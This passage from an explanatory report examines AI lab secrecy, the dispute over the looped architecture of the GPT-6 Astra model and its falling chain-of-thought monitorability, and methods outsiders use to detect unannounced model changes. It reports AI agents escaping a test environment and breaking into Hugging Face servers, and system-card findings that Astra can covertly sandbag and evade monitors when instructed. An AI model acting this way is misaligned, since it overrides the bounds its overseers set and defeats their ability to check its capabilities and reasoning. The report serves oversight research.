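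| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords and separate secrecy agreements, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | A state operation with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, approval by two people for the most sensitive material, travel rules, checks on publications |
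| 5 | A top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, no staff who belong to more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

Most measures at the upper levels depend on compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data. She needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At level 1, any employee can open any team's files. At level 3, a member of the other team writes her a summary of how the results vary, without revealing the recipe, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes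 through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical details.

Compartments also reduce the unilateralist's curse. If a company cuts the number of people who know a method from 20 to 5, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one of them publishes it falls from 64% to 23%. But compartments make some hidden capability changes more likely to go unnoticed. A safety tester who knows nothing about a new training method is less likely to guess which abilities it might have improved, and fewer employees can warn anyone outside the company.

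Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to do to protect a particular insight from a particular adversary. They do not recommend a level of protection or say which insights a company should keep secret. Their evidence is mainly the judgement of 20 experts, most of them security specialists. Only one participant is listed with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, which may affect the estimates of how much the stricter rules would slow research. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, but disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest measures would justify the damage to productivity and working life. Those with a traditional cybersecurity background were more doubtful about expensive physical defences than those from intelligence work.

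### Three motives for silence

A company that declines to describe a method may be trying to prevent harm, protect a trade secret, or avoid questions about whether its safeguards are still adequate. In each case, it could say only that the details are sensitive.

Bostrom's terms help to separate the reasons for withholding a method by who would be harmed if it were disclosed. Disclosure would harm the public if criminals could use the method. If a competitor could use it, the company would lose an advantage, which Bostrom classes as an intellectual property hazard. This harms the company, but the public might well benefit from the competition. He also points out that information about a criminal's whereabouts is hazardous to the criminal, although everyone else benefits when the police have it. A company that fears a justified investigation is in a similar position.

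Whom the company is willing to tell also offers a clue to its motive. A company that only wants to prevent misuse has little reason to hide the existence or size of an improvement from a regulator that can keep a secret. A company protecting a trade secret might hesitate to give the regulator a written description of the method, which could leak, but it could still share its test results. If it withholds the results as well, avoiding scrutiny becomes a more likely motive, though this isn't conclusive because even the news that a method works can help a rival. Outside reviewers received more detail about Mythos Preview than the public did, which fits preventing misuse or protecting a trade secret better than avoiding scrutiny.

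A company's claim that a method would be catastrophic in the wrong hands is also hard to believe if the company protects the method only against opportunistic hackers. The company should also be able to explain why it developed the method, since Bostrom notes that people can respond to hazardous information by putting less effort into discovering it.

Most companies probably have several motives for secrecy. A real danger to the public is also a convenient excuse for protecting profits, and staff may sincerely believe in the danger while benefiting from the secrecy. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they naturally come to see publication as a threat to national security. These incentives are a reason to have someone outside the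 company judge its claims about danger, but they don't show that the claims are false.

### GPT-2 and MIRI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It released the weights of the larger versions only later, in stages, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

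Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version, to show that a malicious group could easily have done the same. They could do this because OpenAI had described the method, though it had held back the weights. With o1, OpenAI instead sold access to the model and kept the method secret. Other researchers objected to the delay on inconsistent grounds. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

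OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In hindsight, the caution looks excessive for that model, which was far weaker than many that anyone can now download. But the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't prove that the staged release was useless, and OpenAI also wanted to try out the practice before it had a more dangerous model. The replication is more useful evidence, because it suggests that withholding weights achieves little if the method is public and the training is affordable. Training a leading model is now far more expensive, so withholding weights should protect for longer than it did in 2019.

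In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. MIRI worried that its work might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea would be safe to share.

At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders said that the main research programme behind this policy had largely failed, and MIRI later turned mostly to policy and public communication. This makes the policy hard to judge. No dangerous result is known to have leaked, but outsiders can't tell whether there was one to protect. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, but it prevented other researchers from spotting mistakes or building on unfinished work. Donors also had to rely on the institute's own account of its progress.

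### The case for openness

The argument from rediscovery is that secrecy does harm from the first day, while its benefits end once someone else finds the method. If a rival will probably find it within four months, a company can prevent at most four months of misuse by keeping quiet. That delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it, for instance to repair important software, but it is worth much less if they don't know that anything is coming. This argument for openness is also weaker when the people most likely to find the method are careful and publication would mainly help a larger, less careful group.

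Safety researchers often need technical details. For example, they can't calculate the opaque serial depth of a looped model without knowing how many layers it has, how often it repeats them and whether the passes share a cache. A new training method might also make a model's chain of thought a poorer guide to its reasoning, and outsiders told only that the model has improved would have no particular reason to check. Developers can study such problems themselves, but they have less incentive than outsiders to publish bad news about their own products. Other companies might later adopt the method without knowing about its side effects.

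Some details help safety researchers much more than they help a rival. Knowing how many passes a looped model makes helps a researcher judge its depth but gives a rival very little help with training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction with Dr. Chen's summary, which answers her question without containing the recipe. Other details are useful to both groups, so who receives them matters more than how they are worded. One example is the reward that a developer used in reinforcement learning. A researcher would need it to check whether the model had learned to deceive, and a competitor could copy it.

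Openness also helps outsiders hold companies to account. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are generally cautious about publication, acknowledge that open research lets the public see some of what happens inside AI laboratories. Without it, a regulator has to accept a developer's word that a change is minor, or that a method is too dangerous to explain. Bostrom notes that partial information can itself be dangerous, in which case the best response is to provide more.

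A regulator would need more than test results. If the fictional company submits accurate scores for its improved model but doesn't mention the extra passes, the regulator has no reason to ask whether six passes would improve it further.

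## What happened when the design of GPT-6 Astra was reported?

Most of what the public knows about the design of GPT-6 Astra comes from one news story and the argument that followed. The Information, a technology news site, published the story on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model. Its reporter, Amir Efrati, cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development and wrote that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping a model's layers. He wrote that the technique improved Astra's performance but meant that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the story, including its caveat that this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself.

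AI companies read chains of thought, usually with the help of other models, to catch misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well people can judge its behaviour and intentions from that text. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who mentioned that investigation and called OpenAI's use of the technique "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

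OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces his post. He said he wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

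This post neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looped transformers to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to a confirmation. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, declined to confirm or deny the reporting. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, wrote that it would be one of the darkest days of the AI era when a leading lab trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model, and that this had not yet happened. These statements are compatible if Korbak meant a model that can reason at length without writing anything, rather than one that makes a few extra passes. Astra therefore probably uses a small amount of looping, and the dispute is mainly about how much that matters.

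### What the depth figure settles

If OpenAI measured depth in the usual way, as the longest chain of steps that each depend on the last, Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming version of the story, in which Astra runs through all its layers dozens of times before it writes a token. Pachocki's post reassured some of the people who had reacted most strongly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the story very bad if true. After the post, he called it great news because the increase in unwritten computation seemed to be minor.

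An increase of that size would also be unremarkable for a new model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary models grows by 22% a year, which would roughly double it over that time without any looping (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0).

But OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. Pachocki also didn't say whether he was counting layers or smaller operations. Geoffrey Irving doubts that a limit on depth guarantees much unless the limit is very low. He had predicted that OpenAI would defend itself by saying that a looped model still writes a token every so often. He called this a "fake bound" and compared it to a company saying that it monitors chains of thought without saying how often its monitors fail.

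The figure might also cover only the computation between one token and the next. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post, suggests that Astra's passes might share a cache, which would let the unwritten chain grow with the length of the answer even if the depth for each token stayed small. Pachocki doesn't say in his post whether Astra works this way. One commenter thought OpenAI's statements would border on outright lies if it did, so this seems unlikely. But that inference assumes OpenAI is being honest, and a short answer from the company would be better evidence.

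### Greenblatt's three questions

Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at Redwood Research that summer, first said that the reported design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He welcomed the information about depth but thought it left the most important questions unanswered.

One question was whether Astra has a "dial" that could easily raise its depth and performance. Pachocki's figure describes OpenAI's current models and gives no range of loop counts used in training, so it doesn't settle the question. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, assuming that a single pass is shallower than GPT-4. A comment quoted in the post suggests that a variable loop count is rarely worth having, because it usually means giving up a separate cache for each pass. If OpenAI trained Astra at one fixed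 loop count, a higher setting might not help.

Whether OpenAI could easily make Astra deeper largely determines whether the model involves a hidden capability change or only a hidden design. OpenAI tested Astra with its final architecture, so the published scores already include whatever looping added. Outsiders would be relying on scores that are too low only if OpenAI could easily add depth and had not tested the result.

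Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's unwritten reasoning was a large or above-trend improvement. Outsiders can test this, at least roughly, by giving a model problems and not letting it write anything before the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this with mathematics problems before the release. It measured a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model solves about half the time. Mowshowitz reads Astra's result as about 30 minutes, while he would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from its general capabilities. The institute had limited time, and cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

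*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a different test of OpenAI's models. Each problem gave four variables small starting values, then changed them in a long series of steps, most of which depended on earlier results. The model had to reply with only the final value, and a check confirmed that it had used no reasoning tokens. Before its success rate fell to 50%, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. About three years of progress from GPT-4 to Sol had therefore less than doubled the number of steps a model could handle.

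The author later found that Astra could predict the answers to some long but simple problems without working through every step. On two new versions of the test that made such guessing much harder, all the models did worse, but Astra was still about three times ahead. This is one person's experiment on artificial problems, and it includes no models from other companies because Anthropic's system blocked the requests. Still, its result agrees with the institute's, and the problems were randomly generated, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them before.

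These results may be consistent with what Pachocki said, because a small increase in depth could have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research on ordinary models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six, since 1.3^2.6 is about 2 and 2^2.6 is about 6. The researchers weren't very confident in the 1.3, loops may do less than new layers, and minutes of human work aren't the same as steps in a calculation. Still, a sevenfold lead over GPT-4 is not good evidence that Astra is more than twice as deep. It better supports the concern that even an increase in depth "within a factor of two" could greatly extend what a model can do without written reasoning.

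Greenblatt's remaining question was whether the design makes it natural to increase depth enormously in a later model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought it did, and said that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could massively increase looping and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Greenblatt said he would be much less concerned if Astra made only a few passes and more of them brought little benefit. Published research so far mostly suggests this is the case, with large looped models using two to four passes.

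This may change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says looped designs may become more practical as companies spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning and less on pre-training. It also says a model twice as deep as GPT-4 probably couldn't devise a robust plan against its overseers without writing any of it down, but one 10 or 20 times as deep might. Nobody has published a test of whether that much depth would be worthwhile in a model of Astra's size.

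### How much less monitorable is Astra?

OpenAI released the model on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains the kind of measurement that Irving's objection requires. OpenAI tested how often monitors caught misbehaviour when they could see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Even the monitor that saw both the chain of thought and the actions did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

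Mowshowitz notes that monitorability stayed nearly perfect in some tests and fell mostly in those involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. One reason for the decrease is that Astra writes less while it reasons, so a monitor has less to read. Monitors that look only at actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. A low score is better because it suggests the model could not easily disguise its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

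OpenAI also found that when Astra was instructed to do badly on an evaluation without giving itself away, it could evade even monitors designed to catch this. In the system card, OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This is a more immediate problem for anyone relying on a low test score than a few extra passes through the layers. Mowshowitz points out that testers could still notice scores that don't fit with a model's other abilities.

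OpenAI had told the model to behave this way, so the result shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text. In one test, Astra had to solve extra mathematics problems that required written working, and a monitor looking for that working always found it. OpenAI therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The UK institute ran out of time to complete its own tests of how well Astra can be monitored as an agent, which limits the independent evidence on this.

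OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to do what people intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mowshowitz objects that some of the card's evidence on alignment depends on the monitoring that has become less reliable. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought is harder to read could receive fewer of them without behaving better. This problem doesn't affect tests that measure behaviour directly.

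### Why did monitorability fall?

OpenAI does not blame the architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gives three other causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

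Korbak, who was investigating the rise in controllability at OpenAI, reported that controllability had grown during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations, it also correlated strongly with what a model could do without written reasoning. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and said neither architecture changes nor direct training pressure on the chain of thought had caused it.

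The correlation doesn't exclude looping as a cause. Extra passes are one way to make a model better at reasoning without writing, so looping could contribute to the ability that Korbak and Pachocki hold responsible. Better pre-training could produce the same correlation. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training two otherwise similar models, one with looping and one without, and comparing how well monitors work on each. Neither Pachocki's essay nor the published findings quoted from the card include such a comparison. OpenAI says in the card that it is still trying to understand the increase in controllability and whether the increase can be reversed.

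Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability fully explains the drop in monitorability. The drop was larger than earlier trends implied, and as far as he knows nobody predicted it. OpenAI reported in a March paper that reinforcement learning made chains of thought less controllable, but with Astra the opposite happened. He thinks looping may have contributed more than OpenAI believes, though he also suggests other causes. For example, the training data may now contain many discussions of how laboratories monitor chains of thought, or OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as Anthropic once did.

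Epoch AI's index gives his doubts some support. Astra's overall capability was almost exactly on trend, so a general jump in intelligence should not by itself have caused an unusually large drop in monitorability. This isn't conclusive, because the index mostly measures what models can do when they are free to reason in writing, and pre-training could have improved unwritten reasoning much more than overall performance.

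*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that post-training alone can make a model's reasoning harder to read, so a model can become less monitorable without becoming deeper. Pachocki could therefore be right both that Astra is not unusually deep and that monitoring is getting worse. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong about the cause. A company can stop using a particular technique, but if monitorability falls simply because models are getting smarter, every developer will face the problem.

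### Was the alarm overstated?

Raschka thought people were reacting too negatively. He called looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and said it does no more to hide a chain of thought than extra layers would. A model that makes more passes might need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so might a larger model, and he gave the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the bigger GPT-5.6 Sol as an example. A commentator who posts as xuan agreed that the reaction was too negative, since researchers had known about the technique for years, but promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to run the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token.

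Some press coverage was misleading. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and looping saves memory, not computation, but Kahn's article describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer and as using less computing power for each prompt. On the available evidence, Astra did not reason entirely in "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, although some people feared that it did.

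Raschka's comparison with a larger model is a good answer to the claim that looping makes Astra uniquely opaque, but a weaker one to worries about later models. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he was not too concerned about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but thought a gradual slide towards many loops would be very bad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still thought companies were in something of a race to the bottom. Other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, so he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

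Mowshowitz similarly accepts that Astra does not reason in neuralese and that people can still monitor it, but he thinks OpenAI is risking a safeguard it depends on. If deeper models work better, a company that keeps its models shallow will fall behind unless its rivals do the same. Micah Carroll of OpenAI saw one reason they might, which is that responsible developers will soon be unable to make full use of models they can't monitor. Mowshowitz thinks careless companies should eventually hold back too, because customers won't want unreliable systems, but he fears this could happen too late.

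OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show a model is aligned. The quoted commitment doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it. Mowshowitz wants public commitments with stated limits. He doesn't yet support a general pause in AI development, but says he would if capabilities kept advancing at this pace, alignment problems continued and effective monitoring disappeared.

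Achiam considered chain-of-thought monitoring too fragile to be the long-term basis of safety, and said the industry should not make preserving it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful method is no reason to break it before anyone has a replacement. Shavit seems right, particularly since Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work.

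Achiam also argued that news reports about technical methods help spread advanced capabilities, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify them. The Information's story probably did little harm by explaining the method, since detailed papers on looping were already public. It may have had a larger effect by drawing attention to looping, because it suggested that a leading company had found the method worth using in its best model. But without the story, outsiders would have had no particular reason to ask OpenAI about depth, and Pachocki might never have published his figure. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had by then joined OpenAI, complained that people were arguing about complex technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He wanted independent experts to examine such designs and report to the government and the public.

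### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In September, OpenAI's security team called several employees to meetings and asked three of them, the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. OpenAI fired all three about a week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

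They had been working on the issue the story made public. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-written with Wang and others, that called for preserving chain-of-thought monitoring. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. After the story appeared, he and Korbak publicly supported Pachocki's account of Astra.

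Korbak's contact with Greenblatt began separately, through METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had allowed the investigation and had assigned Korbak to work with METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records, and Korbak communicated with him through both OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal.

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals, all of which they dispute. Their accounts appear in the Wall Street Journal article, Associated Press (2026) and Financial Express.

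| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party, METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Balesni | He used disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

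All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. They wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation had developed as it went along. They said former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to let outside safety assessors into the company.

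OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the researchers that keeping frontier models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, including its own. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

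Some of this conflict may be about what counts as a violation. An employee could break a rule about approved channels without leaking a design to a journalist, and OpenAI did not accuse the three of being The Information's source in its statement of 9 October. The company had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, and it may have evidence that it hasn't made public. But it fired three people who had argued for more outside scrutiny, and it hasn't explained the alleged breach in enough detail for others to judge. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. There isn't enough public evidence to confirm that or rule it out.

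Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, it could affect other employees in ways that make future changes harder to discover. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. Later in October, OpenAI disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

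## How could outsiders detect a change that was not announced?

The public learned about Astra's design from a leak, but leaks are unreliable. Without one, outsiders have to look for differences in the model's behavior or, if the company gives them access, in how it built and runs the model. In the fictional case, the company fine-tunes its sixty-layer model, raises the number of passes from two to four, and keeps selling it under the same name. How much an outsider could learn about this change depends mostly on their access.

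### Repeating a fixed test

Anyone who can use a model can give it the same tasks every month and watch the score. Suppose a testing group has 500 tasks, and the fictional model solves 60% of them in March and 66% in April. Some of that rise may be luck. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 points in March and 2.1 in April. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

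√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points

A rise of 6 points is therefore about two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. An unchanged model would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A real improvement of 6 points would reach the minimum only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured rise as to enlarge it, and smaller changes would usually be missed. A real improvement has to be about 8.5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

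Adding tasks improves precision slowly. It takes about 4,800 tasks for a rise from 60% to 62% to equal two standard errors. Comparing the results task by task can help much more, because the formula above treats the two months as separate samples even though the tasks were the same. Suppose the model solved 45 tasks in April that it had failed in March, and failed 15 that it had solved, for a net gain of 30 tasks, or 6 points. If the model had not changed, gains and losses should roughly cancel, with a standard error of √(45 + 15), or about 7.7 tasks. By this measure, the 6-point gain is nearly four standard errors.

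A group that tests every month also has to expect false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12), so it makes sense to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

This method would catch the change to the sixty-layer model if the extra passes helped a lot with the kind of task in the test. The group has to keep its harness the same, and it has to keep its tasks private so that the company doesn't train on them.

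### Is it still the same model?

An outsider can also test only whether the company is still serving the same model, which takes far fewer requests than measuring the model's capabilities. Most research on such tests concerns APIs, the interfaces through which other people's software uses a model.

Before writing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these log probabilities. The values vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The researchers averaged each token's log probability over several requests, repeated this later, and measured the difference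 between the two sets of averages. They then shuffled all the requests into two random groups many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the two dates do, something has probably changed.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open models. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common technique that makes much smaller changes to a model, was harder to detect. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

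Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models there, which blocked one-token requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the model's text. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.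 At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but when two tokens are this close, tiny numerical differences between requests can change which one it gives. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model then gives the same token every time.

Suppose a monitor has five such prompts and sends each one three times a day. With a perfect tie, the model gives the same token all three times with probability 1/4 (2 × 0.5³). An unchanged model would do this on all five prompts about once in a thousand days (0.25⁵), but a model whose ties have all broken would do it every day.

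Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. But the method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word a user sees is not the first one the model writes. OpenAI also hides the original reasoning of its leading models. The researchers excluded endpoints whose average price was above $0.50 per million tokens, so their results provide little evidence about the most expensive models.

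Other audits compare a provider's model with a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin simulated audits of models that a provider had compressed, fine-tuned or swapped for another. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues could detect 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, and they stayed within their false-alarm limit at all 26 honest endpoints they tested. These audits suit open models hosted by someone else, because the auditor needs full access to a reference model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains. Outsiders could not audit the fictional company's model this way because they have no copy of its weights.

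Tracking the first token would probably flag the change to the sixty-layer model quickly, because both the fine-tuning and the extra passes affect that token's probabilities. But new chips or a patch for a safety flaw could set off the same alarm, so an alarm is most useful as a reason to run the 500 tasks again. The rate in the 2025 study was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so rerunning the tasks after each alarm would be affordable. Tracking may miss changes that matter only later in a long answer, including some changes to a harness. It can't detect changes to a model that the company uses only internally, because outsiders have no endpoint to query.

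### Comparison with a trend

If the company made the change before outsiders first tested the model, they have no earlier result to compare with. They can still check whether the model is better than progress elsewhere would suggest, but the Epoch index allows only a rough check. The 90% interval around its forecast for Astra reached almost 6 points above the central estimate, or nearly five months of progress at the recent rate. If the extra passes added 3 points to the fictional model's score, the result could easily look ordinary.

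A model that does stand out could have had more training compute, better data, a new training method or a harness that happens to suit it. The test questions may also have been in its training data. Any of these can produce the same score, so outsiders who find an outlier have reason to look for an explanation but can't tell from the score which one is right. Narrower tests can rule out some explanations.

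### Tests without visible reasoning

Testers who suspect extra passes can tell the model to answer immediately, then check that the API reports no reasoning tokens and that the reply contains only the answer. The score then reflects what the model can do within its layers. This should make the effect of the extra passes easier to see, because in an ordinary test a two-pass model might match a four-pass model by writing a longer chain of thought.

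Random arithmetic problems are well suited to detecting unannounced changes. In the September forum test, Astra could handle three to four times as many dependent steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the version of the problems. A program can generate new problems each month, which prevents the company from training on the exact questions. If the fictional model handled 10 steps in March and 18 in April, a change in depth would be an obvious possible cause.

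Rohan Subramani instead used questions that require chaining facts together. He asked Astra and Sol 24 of these questions, each at least 20 times, and Astra never did worse than Sol. One group of questions described a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The descriptions of the city became increasingly indirect from question to question.

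| How the question identified the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani had made up many of the questions himself, so he no longer strongly suspected that the answers were in Astra's training data. He moved towards thinking that looping especially helps with this kind of reasoning, perhaps because each pass gives the model another chance to look up a fact. That is plausible, but Astra and Sol may differ in size, data and training as well as in looping. A model that recalls obscure facts more reliably would also do better on these chains. Subramani called the study unsystematic and suggested that someone else test more models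 and add error bars.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to turn such results into a time horizon, using a much larger collection of tasks ("CoT" means chain of thought). The researchers fitted a curve to Astra's success rates on tasks that take people different lengths of time, then found the length at which Astra would succeed half the time. But Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and few tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. The estimate from the 31 short-answer benchmarks therefore varied a lot depending on how the researchers handled these two problems.

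| Treatment of the short-answer results | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Real results only | 2.5 hours |
| Ten imaginary benchmarks added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and a score of zero on each | 19 minutes |
| Saturated benchmarks removed | 9 minutes |

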